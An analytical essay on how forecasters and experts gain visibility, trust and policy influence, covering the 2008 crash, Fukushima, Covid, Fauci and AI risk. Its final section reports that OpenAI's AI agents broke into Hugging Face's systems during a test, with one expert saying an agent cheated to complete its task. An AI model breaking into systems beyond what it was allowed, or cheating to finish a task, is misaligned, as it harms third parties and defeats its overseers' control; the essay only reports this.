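In a hypothetical group of 1,000 forecasters, 20 have real skill at spotting a crash. Each skilled forecaster has a 50 per cent chance of calling the next one, and each of the other 980 has a 5 per cent chance. About 10 skilled forecasters and 49 unskilled ones will call it. A correct call therefore raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 2 per cent to 17 per cent (10 in 59). This is real evidence of skill, but a forecaster who called the crash is still about five times as likely to be unskilled as skilled.

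If the same chances apply again and the unskilled guess afresh each time, 5 skilled forecasters and two or three unskilled ones will be right both times, so a second correct call raises the chance of skill to 67 per cent. But some people always expect a crash. If 40 of the 49 unskilled forecasters who were right the first time were permanent pessimists, all 40 will be right again, along with the 5 skilled forecasters and hardly anyone else, and the chance of skill will be only about 11 per cent. Telling the two groups apart requires checking their forecasts from quiet years, when the pessimists were also predicting disaster.

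Roubini's critics call him a permanent pessimist. An economist quoted in ABC News' *The Man Who Saw It Coming* said he had predicted a recession "repeatedly for many years", and a financial writer quoted in InvestmentNews' *Nouriel Roubini* said he had predicted one every year from 2004 to 2008. Roubini rejects the label, and some evidence supports him. In January 2007 he wrote that a recession had become less likely, and according to InvestmentNews' *Economy's 'Dr. Doom' looks to bright side*, he forecast growth of about 3 per cent for 2011.

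His forecasts were poor in the years when his audience was largest. In August 2008 he said that "a good third of the regional banks won't make it", according to Harvard Magazine's *Bearer of Bad News* (2008). About 500 of more than 8,000 American banks failed over the next six years. In January 2009 he said oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it reached $80. In March he expected the main American share index to fall below 600, but it rose 65 per cent in nine months. Broadcasters seem to have kept inviting him anyway. One blog counted 46 media appearances in the first 54 days of 2011.

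### Studies of bold and famous forecasters

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct extreme forecast can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence will rarely predict one. A forecaster who overreacts to a single clue will predict them often, and so will make many of the correct extreme forecasts as well as many of the wrong ones. They derived this from a formal model and tested it in two laboratory experiments and on forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey.

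In a survey of about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005, those who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. A forecast counted as extreme if it was at least 20 per cent above or below the average. According to the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), the analyst with the most correct extreme calls, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others. In another case, an economist correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

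The result applies only loosely to 2008. A forecast of 2.4 per cent inflation counts as extreme if the average forecast is 2 per cent. There was also no crash in those three years. Denrell and Fang scored accuracy across all forecasts, whereas someone deciding how much capital a bank should hold might accept several false alarms to avoid missing one disaster.

Bold forecasters may also be seeking attention, in which case their forecasts are a poor test of their judgement. Denrell thought the economists in the survey had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But Mitchell and Pearce, who studied interest rate and exchange rate forecasts from the same newspaper's panel, found signs that independent forecasters, who have more to gain from standing out, made more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. Either way, the public has little reason to trust the next bold forecast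 from the same person.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years from 284 experts, who had more than 12 years' experience on average. He then checked whether, for example, events they called 80 per cent likely happened about 80 per cent of the time. Most experts did badly. Years of experience and access to classified information made no difference, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). But Begley, in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*, reports that the more the media celebrated an expert, the less accurate the expert was.

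Tetlock traced the difference to ways of thinking. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it to everything, while "foxes" draw on many smaller ideas, and the foxes forecast better. Hedgehogs are probably also livelier media guests. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants a lot of media attention. Fame could also make experts overconfident, and we can't tell from the correlation which comes first.

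These were mostly forecasts about politics and the economy, and someone who understands reactor cooling may make better forecasts about reactors. The finding also doesn't justify ignoring experts, since Tetlock's experts beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful" in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*.

### When the reasoning counts for more than the forecast

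The best reply to all this is that a warning can contain more than a yes or no. A forecaster who says that house prices will fall, that banks hold the losses and that lending between them will freeze has made three claims, and a lucky guesser is unlikely to get all of them right. Of the 59 forecasters in the earlier example who called the crash, 10 were skilled and 49 were lucky. If 8 of the skilled ones and only 5 of the lucky ones had also described the mechanism correctly in advance, then 62 per cent of those who did so (8 of 13) would be skilled, compared with 17 per cent of all 59.

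FT Alphaville defends Roubini's 2006 speech by arguing that, even if the recession had been mild, his reasoning would have shown readers how a housing collapse could spread through the financial system. Judged by its reasoning, Rajan's speech does even better, because his audience could check parts of it immediately. He showed that, by one common measure of default risk, banks were no safer than before, although they had sold off a great deal of risk. His proposed remedy, which people could consider without knowing when a crash would come, was to make investment managers keep perhaps 10 per cent of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

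Bezemer makes a similar argument for his whole list. He accepts that a stopped clock is right twice a day, but says that lucky guessers should have little theory in common, whereas his twelve all worried about debt and inflated asset prices. But he selected them for having been right. He did not count the people who held the same theory and saw nothing coming, or who had predicted crashes that never came. Their theories also differed more than he suggests, since Harrison relied on an 18-year cycle in land prices and Schiff on the Austrian school of economics. And Bezemer finished the paper in June 2009, when forecasters still expected the Australian economy to shrink, so he counted Keen's forecast as a success. City A.M.'s *Ignore the cranks* takes the sceptical view that, with so many cranks about, one of them is bound to guess right.

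An explanation is good evidence of foresight only if the expert gave it beforehand and in some detail. After a crash, people can easily read a precise mechanism into an old, vague remark, as the later accounts of Roubini's speech show.

### The cost of warning early

People who warn too soon can lose their audience before the danger arrives. In July 2008, Evan Davis, who had been the BBC's economics editor during the boom, said journalists had not warned people loudly or clearly enough. Polis' *Financial journalism* (2008) quotes him as adding that "some of us suffered from giving the warnings a bit too early" and that by about 2005 the warning "was beginning to lose credibility".

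If an economist correctly warns that there is a 10 per cent chance of a crash each year, there is still a 59 per cent chance that none will come in five years. If none comes, the economist will probably look foolish.

Acting on an early warning could also be expensive. Richebächer was right in 2001 that house prices would eventually crash, but they rose for almost five more years, and even at the bottom of the market an average American house cost more than it had when he wrote. Baker sold his Washington flat in May 2004 because he felt like a fool holding on to it, but prices in his neighbourhood didn't peak until 18 months later. Roubini's timing helped his reputation, since he gave his most famous speech only 15 months before the recession.

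Rajan had a different problem, because he was describing dangers that had grown under Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, at a Jackson Hole meeting that was close to a farewell party for Greenspan. Rajan told the Minneapolis Fed that his listeners' bigger objection was that the central bank could clean up after any crash, as it had after 1998 and 2000.

Davis later defended the press's failure to warn the public. According to *Press failings left public unprepared for global crash, say financial journalists*, he said that if economists, regulators and politicians all take one view, it is not the media's job to "bang a drum completely at odds". This is close to what Bennett's theory of indexing would predict. Such an approach also means that people outside government who give early warnings get the least coverage when their warnings would be most useful.

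### Ishibashi, Hansen and the first weeks of Covid

Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist at Kobe University, gave probably the best early warning of the Fukushima accident. In 1997 he coined the term *genpatsu-shinsai* for an earthquake and a nuclear accident that make each other worse. He described how a great earthquake could cut a plant's outside power and disable its backup generators, leading to a meltdown in a region where the earthquake had already wrecked roads and hospitals. In 2006 he resigned from a government committee on earthquake safety at nuclear plants because he thought its new rules were too weak. He worried most about another plant, Hamaoka, and more about shaking than flooding, but the sequence of failures he described was largely what happened at Fukushima.

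After the accident, Ishibashi spoke to the same parliamentary committee as Hiroaki Koide, and parliament later appointed Ishibashi to its inquiry. But Koide seems to have become much more famous. In March 2011 people needed somebody who could explain reactors and radiation, and Ishibashi, a seismologist, had already made his main contribution.

James Hansen's forecasts are easier to score. In 1988 he published three scenarios for future warming and considered the middle one the most plausible. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked old climate models against later temperatures and found that this scenario had overestimated the warming by about half, mostly because it assumed too much growth in methane and in the chemicals used in fridges and aerosols. When they adjusted for that, the model's response to greenhouse gases was consistent with what had happened. So Hansen was right about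 the direction and cause of the change but overestimated the amount. Colleagues who said in 1989 that he was claiming more than the data could yet prove also had a point. The Marshall Institute, which had blamed the sun for most of the earlier warming, did far worse, because the planet has kept warming since then without a rise in the sun's output.

Some of the most prominent Covid experts began by reassuring people. Anthony Fauci said in mid-February 2020 that the risk to Americans was "just minuscule", though he added that this could change. On 2 February Roberto Burioni told Italian television viewers that the risk in Italy was zero because the virus was not circulating there, although in January he had wanted travellers from China quarantined. Three weeks later Italy was sealing off towns. Both men remained among the most quoted scientists in the Italian press for the next two years,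 so these early statements did them little lasting harm.

Other people had seen more of the danger. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about the disease on 30 December 2019. The police reprimanded him, and he became famous across China only around the time he died of it in February. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, said that month that 40 to 70 per cent of people might catch the virus within a year. It spread more slowly than that, but the share was about right, since a later estimate found that 44 per cent had been infected by November 2021. Taleb and two colleagues also called for sharp limits on travel in January 2020, arguing that nobody should wait for good data on a threat that can multiply. This second success is some evidence of good judgement, though he advises extreme caution about many things.

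John Ioannidis, whose citation record is among the strongest in medicine, erred the other way. In March 2020 he warned that governments were making huge decisions without reliable data, and described a scenario in which about 10,000 Americans would die. More than a million did. He offered the figure as an illustration, and he was right that the data were poor, but his scientific standing did not keep him from being wrong by a factor of a hundred.

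## Whether visibility lasts and turns into trust and influence

Anthony Fauci's reassuring remarks of February 2020 did little harm at first to public trust in him. Two months later, about 78 per cent of American adults trusted him for reliable information on the coronavirus, according to polls by KFF (2020), a health research organisation. Pollsters kept asking about him for six years, including more than three after he left his post, so his case is an unusually good record of how much trust an expert keeps after the initial alarm.

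Visibility can last. Most scientists who were prominent in Italian newspapers in the first weeks of Covid stayed prominent for two years, although climate scientists became less prominent relative to politicians soon after 1988. But experts can remain well known after people stop believing them, and governments can ignore even those whom most people believe.

### How Fauci became a partisan figure

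In April 2020, Republicans trusted Fauci almost as much as Democrats did. The 2020 figures below come from KFF. The later figures come from a release by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which Medical Xpress (2022) republished. Those later figures include people who only lean towards a party.

| Date | Question about Fauci | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
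| April 2020 | Trust him for reliable information on coronavirus | 80 | 77 |
| September 2020 | Same | 86 | 48 |
| April 2021 | Confident in his information on Covid | 92 | 47 |
| January 2022 | Same | 88 | 36 |

The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' trust in Fauci grew from 3 points to 38 in five months, although he had held the same job since 1984. KFF later asked about trust in him on vaccines instead of on the virus in general, and Republican trust fell from 47 per cent in December 2020 to 25 per cent by April 2022 (KFF, 2022).

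Fauci's relationship with President Donald Trump had changed because Trump wanted to reopen the economy while Fauci kept warning about rising infections. Fauci's early mistakes began to count against him once the White House had a reason to use them, and in July 2020 its officials gave reporters a list of things he had got wrong earlier in the year.

Deborah Birx is a good comparison because she belonged to the same White House task force and spoke at the same briefings. In September 2020, 70 per cent of Republicans trusted her, but only 44 per cent of Democrats did. A month earlier, Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, had said on television that she had no confidence in Birx, whom she described as Trump's appointee. Voters seem to have trusted whichever official they associated with their own side.

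Republican trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, fell by 30 points over the same five months, so Fauci's personality was probably not the main reason either. KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* shows Republican trust in the agency dropping from 90 per cent in March 2020 to 40 per cent in September 2023. It partly recovered after Trump won the 2024 election and appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary, while Democrats' trust, which had stayed high under Joe Biden, began to fall.

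Some Republicans surely had their own reasons for distrust. In early March 2020 Fauci said people had no reason to walk around in masks, and a month later the government recommended them. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) lists scientists' errors about masks and vaccines among the causes of a lasting loss of trust. Someone who lost a business in a lockdown could also, without prompting from a politician, resent the people who had advised lockdowns. But Democrats lived through the same reversals and their trust in Fauci rose, so the errors alone can't explain the split.

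Confidence in Fauci declined slowly among all adults. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Federal Health Officials Items* (2026), 71 per cent were confident in his information about Covid in April 2021, and 63 per cent in January 2023, just after he left government. The pollsters then switched to a broader question about public health, on which 60 per cent were confident in him in October 2023, between 54 and 58 per cent from February 2025 to April 2026, and 50 per cent in August 2026. The share who were "not at all confident" rose from 12 per cent in April 2021 to 30 per cent in August 2026, though the change of question makes these two figures only roughly comparable.

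The latest drop followed a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026, at which Fauci declined to answer more than 100 questions and invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. The hearing may well have caused the drop, but the pollsters had also added new people to their panel just before the August survey, which could account for a little of it.

### Confidence in scientists as a group

Scientists in general lost much less public confidence. In April 2020, 87 per cent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest, according to Axios' report on the Pew Research Center's surveys. The share fell to 73 per cent in 2023 and was 76 per cent in 2024. In the latest survey (Pew Research Center, 2026), it was 77 per cent overall, 90 per cent among Democrats and 65 per cent among Republicans. The gap between the parties has been about the same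 since 2021. Pew Research Center also finds that Americans still have more confidence in scientists than in business leaders and elected officials.

Confidence in scientists fell by about 10 points between 2020 and the latest survey, while trust in Fauci, the country's most famous scientist, fell by 28. The pollsters asked different questions about Fauci and about scientists, so the exact ratio means little, but a difference this large is probably real. A politician can attack one man by name, and someone who has stopped trusting him can still think of other scientists when a pollster asks about the profession.

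### Threats and colleagues' disapproval

Fauci also received death threats and sought security because of them, according to *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (Neergaard and Swenson, 2026). Many less famous scientists had similar experiences. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about Covid. More than two thirds reported bad experiences as a result, 22 per cent had received threats of physical or sexual violence, and 15 per cent had received death threats. Six said someone had physically attacked them.

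The scientists chose whether to take part, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. In 2022 the journal *Science* published a survey of 510 researchers who had written papers on Covid, whether or not they had appeared in the media. Thirty-eight per cent reported at least one kind of attack, from insults to death threats. This lower figure suggests that publicity raises the risk, though the two journals asked different questions.

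In *Nature*'s survey, the scientists attacked most often were the most likely to say that the attacks had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media again. Yet about 85 per cent of all respondents described their dealings with the media as always or mostly positive. Neither journal checked what the scientists did afterwards. *Nature* also couldn't count researchers who had never given an interview because of what happened to colleagues, so the loss of potential experts may be larger than the survey suggests.

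Some experts keep speaking publicly despite threats. In 2021 the Belgian virologist Marc Van Ranst gave interviews from the safe house where he and his family had to hide while police searched for a heavily armed soldier who had threatened him.

Other scientists can also make visibility unpleasant. Joubert and colleagues cite research in which scientists approved of public communication in general but criticised colleagues who seemed "a little too comfortable with the camera and the microphone". Some visible scientists publish extra papers to counter suspicions that they have neglected their research. Those with strong reputations cope best with this criticism, so younger researchers have good reason to leave interviews to older ones.

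### The return of Keynesian economics in 2008

Economists after the banking crash are a good case for studying whether fame brings power, because they were equally famous when governments followed their advice and when governments stopped. *Consensus, Dissensus, and Economic Ideas* (Farrell and Quiggin, 2017) traces what happened through public statements and interviews with participants.

Keynesian economists believe that a deep slump can feed on itself, because each spending cut by a household or company reduces somebody else's income, and that person then spends less too. The government can break the cycle by borrowing and spending, which economists call fiscal stimulus. Before 2007 most leading economists seemed to agree that stimulus did not work, and left central banks to manage demand.

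This apparent agreement reversed within about a year. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the head of the IMF, called for government spending at the Davos conference in January 2008, and in November he proposed a stimulus worth 2 per cent of world output. Paul Krugman, who won the Nobel prize in economics that October, argued for stimulus in his *New York Times* column, and the column visibly influenced Barack Obama's thinking. Martin Feldstein, a prominent opponent of Keynesian ideas, publicly came to support stimulus, and conversions like his made economists look united.

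The remaining opponents were hard to hear. Some at the University of Chicago wrote short papers, often on their personal web pages, and Krugman and others answered them in publications with far more readers. Officials at the European Central Bank had doubts but kept them private. There was little debate even at the IMF. Its chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, recalled that "basically the troops just went along".

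So some economists seemed to agree only because they hadn't objected publicly. Farrell and Quiggin argue that this didn't matter, because a consensus only has to appear real to influence policy. A finance minister who rejects what every prominent economist recommends has to explain why, and cannot cite objections that nobody has made in public.

Germany's government had the hardest time resisting calls for stimulus. In December 2008 its finance minister, Peer Steinbrück, was still mocking "crass Keynesianism". But the country's Council of Economic Experts had just called for a much stronger stimulus, reversing a position it had held since the early 1970s. The council consisted of five professors with considerable independence. The leader of the Social Democrats in parliament proposed abolishing it, and Angela Merkel complained to her party that Germany too often trusted experts who weren't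 really experts. In January 2009 her government announced a second stimulus of €50 billion.

Farrell and Quiggin give the economists much of the credit for Germany's change of policy, because the country's bargaining power had not weakened and its leaders seemed to like stimulus no better than before. They may overstate the economists' influence. German exports were collapsing that winter, and large companies and trade unions were also asking for help, so the government could have changed its policy because the economy had got worse, whatever its advisers thought.

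### How the agreement broke in 2010

In early 2010, investors began to panic about Greece's debts. Alberto Alesina, an Italian economist at Harvard, had argued with Silvia Ardagna that spending cuts could help an economy grow by making investors more confident. European Union finance ministers asked him to write a paper, which he presented at their meeting that April, and they cited it in their official statement. Kenneth Rogoff, who had privately supported a larger American stimulus a year earlier, published a paper with Carmen Reinhart that linked high government debt to slow growth.

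Germany's finance ministry could now say that economists were split and that its own position was one side of a respectable debate. At the G20 summit in June, governments in effect gave up on coordinating further stimulus.

Opponents of stimulus could make economists look divided without winning the argument. Suppose 95 of 100 economists agree and the other five say nothing, so the profession looks united to a minister. If the five then speak and ministers quote them, voters see a dispute, even though nobody has changed their mind. In 2010 some economists did change their minds, which made the dispute more convincing.

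Politicians also influenced economists. Economists admire colleagues whose work affects policy, so the ministers' invitation gave Alesina's argument more weight within the profession, and other economists had to take it seriously. Krugman was harsher in a reply to Farrell and Quiggin, quoted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, where he wrote that anti-Keynesian arguments were to a great extent "invented on the fly". Krugman and Quiggin are not neutral judges, since both have defended Keynesian policy in print. But Bird's *The Collapse of Consensus* also describes the Keynesian agreement as a brief interlude.

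In the debate over government debt, experts' influence depended more on their usefulness to policymakers than on whether they were right. In 2012 the German finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, cited Reinhart and Rogoff's paper in support of cutting debt. A year later other economists found a spreadsheet error and other problems that had exaggerated its main result. Keynesian ideas recovered among academics and at the IMF, but Germany was still blocking calls for a joint stimulus in 2016.

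Froud, Moran and colleagues argue in *Opportunity lost* that critics of the banks had a similarly brief opportunity in Britain. The crash discredited the financial industry's claims about itself, and the public was angry. But in July 2009 the government proposed only timid reforms, which became law almost unchanged in April 2010. The next serious pressure for reform came mainly from dissenting officials inside the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority.

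### Whom governments consulted after Fukushima

Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 the government replaced it with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority, which introduced stricter safety rules the following July. The critics had complained about the old arrangement for years, so they got something they wanted.

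The experts who became prominent after the Fukushima accident did not get to run Japan's new nuclear regulator. Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, had spent most of his career at a state nuclear research institute. Anti-nuclear groups opposed his appointment for that reason, although he had joined other nuclear scientists in a public apology after the accident and had worked on decontamination in Fukushima. Despite his fame, Hiroaki Koide never got a government post, and he was still an assistant professor when he retired from Kyoto University in 2015.

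Germany went further than Japan and consulted nuclear specialists less. Within days of the accident, Merkel suspended her own plan to keep the country's reactors running longer and had the oldest ones taken offline. She then appointed a 17-member ethics commission on energy, led by Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, the head of the national research foundation. The commission had no nuclear engineers. Its members included two bishops, a trade union leader, the head of the chemical company BASF and Ulrich Beck, a sociologist famous for his writing on risk.

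A separate committee of reactor specialists reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. The ethics commission treated nuclear power as a question of which risks a society should accept, and recommended giving it up within a decade. Parliament voted that summer to close the last reactors by the end of 2022, and they shut in April 2023.

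Nobody seems to have counted which experts appeared most on German television that spring. But Ranga Yogeshwar, a physicist and presenter who explained the accident to millions of viewers, was not on the commission. Its members mostly represented institutions whose support Merkel needed, such as churches, industry, unions and research bodies. Merkel had also taken her main step before the commission first met, so it probably did more to make the decision acceptable than to reach it.

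### Brief fame, lasting fame and influence without fame

Birx's fame was brief because her audience depended on the televised White House briefings, which stopped being daily in late April 2020. Her influence lasted longer, since she spent much of the rest of that year travelling to advise state governors. She left the government in January 2021. KFF's published figures on whom Americans trusted in April 2022 included Fauci but not her.

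Fauci has remained famous since he left office, but without influence. Even after a Senate hearing on COVID in July, more Americans were confident in his public health information than in Kennedy's (38 per cent) (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). But Kennedy runs the health department, and in 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Fauci's fame now mostly makes him a target. *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID* (Popli, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who has repeatedly called for Fauci's prosecution, summoned him to the hearing and released his personal pandemic diary. A week later, Paul's committee voted 8 to 7, along party lines, to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress (Greene, 2026, *A Senate Panel Has Voted to Hold Fauci in Contempt of Congress*).

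Kunihiko Shimazaki, a Japanese seismologist, has had influence despite being far less famous than Koide. In 2002 he led a government panel which warned that a great tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima. In 2008 the plant's operator used that assessment to calculate that a wave of almost 16 metres could reach the site, but it did not build defences against one. After the accident the government made Shimazaki one of the new regulator's five commissioners. He led the experts who concluded that a fault under a reactor at Tsuruga was probably active. In 2024 the regulator refused to let that reactor restart, its first such refusal.

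## Who is heard on AI risk, and what a sudden rise in attention could change

Shimazaki, who had warned of the danger early, had influence because Japan's government gave him a post at a regulator that can keep reactors closed. The United States, home to most of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies, has no such regulator for AI, so most people who speak publicly about AI's dangers hold no official post. They also disagree about the main danger. Some worry most about people using AI to carry out attacks, some about AI taking jobs, and others about loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop them. Several of the most eminent researchers think loss of control could lead to human extinction.

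### Whom journalists quote on AI

*Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same team as the German research on Covid coverage. It covers ten German newspapers and magazines from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to the start of April 2024. In 689 articles, the team found 1,247 appearances by people whom journalists quoted on text-generating AI.

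About 30 per cent of these voices came from companies, about 30 per cent from scientific institutions and 12 per cent from politics. Some of the scientists worked for organisations with a stake in the subject, such as company laboratories. Counting them as company voices raises the companies' share to 34 per cent and lowers science's to 25.5 per cent. Politicians and officials made up a much smaller share than in the German Covid coverage.

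The companies' share overstates the AI industry's presence because it includes businesses that only used the technology. From July to September 2023, just over half of the business people in the articles contributed no special knowledge of AI.

Among the people who did have such knowledge, 41 per cent built AI systems, 25 per cent assessed AI's effects on society, and 20 per cent studied how it works. Lüders and colleagues conclude that independent experts on how AI works were scarce. But they classified people partly by employer, so Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, counts as someone who builds AI even when he talks about its effects on society.

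About 83 per cent of the people in the sample appeared only once, close to the 87 per cent of scientists who did so in the Covid sample. Elon Musk, who founded his own AI company in 2023, appeared most often, 33 times, and Altman appeared 32 times, though neither is a researcher.

American coverage may rely more on industry sources. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from early 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. The newspaper called company staff "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat works for a firm that studies the politics of technology, and the sample covers three months of one newspaper.

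Older articles suggest that American reporters consult outsiders quite often. Vicsek and colleagues (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from mid-2021 to mid-2022. An article can count in more than one row of this table:

| Source in the article | Articles | Mainly about costs and problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 155 | 30 |
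| Expert with no company tie | 134 | 34 |
| Government or politician | 35 | 63 |
| Former company employee | 32 | 56 |
| Activist | 8 | 88 |

Outside experts appeared in nearly two thirds of the articles, but articles that cited them were only slightly more critical than those that cited companies. Many university researchers develop AI themselves and hope it succeeds. Articles that cited former employees were more critical, either because the former employees influenced the coverage or because reporters who were already writing critical articles sought them out.

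More than half of these articles discussed AI's technical shortcomings, and few were about catastrophe. Five mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Before ChatGPT, someone who studied how AI might escape human control therefore had little chance of appearing in a newspaper, even if their research was good.

The AI industry was already prominent in British coverage of AI in 2018. A third of articles relied on industry sources, nearly twice as many as relied on academics, and 12 per cent named Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

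### The smaller shock of spring 2023

Attention to AI risk first jumped in the spring of 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model. On 1 May news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

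The statement had only 22 words. CJR (2023), an American magazine about journalism, reported that the signatories kept it short because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that a menu of 30 possible measures would have diluted the message. The signatories listed in Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* include Hinton, Altman, the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a California congressman and a former president of Estonia.

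Most of them were already prominent, at least within the field. Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and had long been among the people named most often in Canadian AI news. Altman had become famous through ChatGPT a few months earlier. Hinton's prominence probably grew the most, because he had helped found the field and had now left a job at one of its largest companies to warn against it. He had scientific standing and inside knowledge, and no longer depended on the industry.

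Hendrycks had finished his doctorate the year before, so the shock clearly made him more visible, but he gained attention largely by collecting signatures from more famous people. Eliezer Yudkowsky was more typical of the people who warned early. He had no degree or university post and had warned about AI since the early 2000s. *Time* published an article by him a week after the pause letter.

The German data show a brief shift towards experts. Before April 2023, most of the people quoted on text-generating AI were users with no special knowledge. That month, these users made up only 15 per cent, while people who built AI made up 35 per cent and people who assessed its effects 18 per cent. The letter may have caused this shift, as Lüders and colleagues suggest. It was directed at AI laboratories, yet it coincided with more quotations from the kind of people who work in them.

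Some of the critics testified before Congress. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that the Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024. She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the nine witnesses in the 2023 hearings were more mixed. Five were executives from OpenAI, IBM, Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic, an OpenAI rival headed by Dario Amodei. The other four were professors: Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the psychologist Gary Marcus and a legal scholar.

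Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's ideas, such as the belief that nobody can stop AI. The timing weakens one of her examples, because Senator Cory Booker used the image of a genie that can't be put back in its bottle at the first hearing, and Nvidia's chief scientist used it only at the third. But the critics who were given a platform did not gain much influence over policy. Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter, and at the hearing where they testified, the chairman said he did not think a pause would happen.

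### The break-in at Hugging Face

By 2026 politicians were paying attention to AI risk even without an accident. *AISN #73*, a May 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes how the subject had entered the political mainstream and reports that American and Chinese leaders had just discussed it in Beijing. The next large event therefore raised attention from an already high level.

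On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Three days later, *Time* published a long article on what needed to change, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. In it, Booth (2026) quoted Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, and staff of three policy and research groups: Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute. He also quoted a New York state legislator, the head of a start-up that oversees AI agents, and an OpenAI employee who would not be named.

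None of these seven people worked for a government AI institute or spoke publicly for a large AI company. On the British radio programmes of 2008, by contrast, City voices explained the crash. OpenAI did not respond to Booth's request for comment, which left room for others. Earlier visibility may also have helped some of the seven. *Time* had already included Hobbhahn and Khlaaf in its 2025 list of influential people in AI, so its reporters already knew of them. Khlaaf had also been a contractor for OpenAI and had audited systems in nuclear plants, so she could compare the two industries' ideas of safety.

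The outsiders could judge the event only from what the companies had published. Several experts told Booth that the lack of detail made it hard to say how serious it was. The unnamed employee knew more and said that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. But an anonymous source cannot gain public authority, however well informed. The same was true of the flu researcher who wouldn't let a reporter print his name.

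Experts also disagreed about what the event meant. Hobbhahn called it a wake-up call about loss of control. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the headlines about a "rogue" agent. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated to get there. The two statements are compatible, since an agent that pursues its task too aggressively can still be dangerous, but they would give readers very different impressions.

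In the following weeks, some of the best information came from OpenAI itself. In August, the newsletter Against Moloch recommended a talk by two OpenAI employees, Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace, as the best primary source so far. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, also published an investigation that month. Reporters were still asking experts for warnings in September, when CBS News published *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

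A handful of articles isn't enough to show who gained most from the break-in, but they suggest that reporters can now call a group of AI specialists outside the companies within a day or two. Few such specialists were available in early 2023.

### The November accusation against Anthropic

On 24 November 2026, as Anthropic was moving to sell shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline "Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public". The Center, which had used Amodei's signature on its 2023 statement on extinction to draw attention to the risk, was now publicising criticism of his company.

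An accusation like this does not show what most experts think of Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, the same newsletter had reported that AI safety advocates were clashing over strategy. But the Center had already influenced which experts the public heard on AI with its 2023 statement, and a newsletter is another way for an organised group to do that.

### Officials who could speak in an emergency

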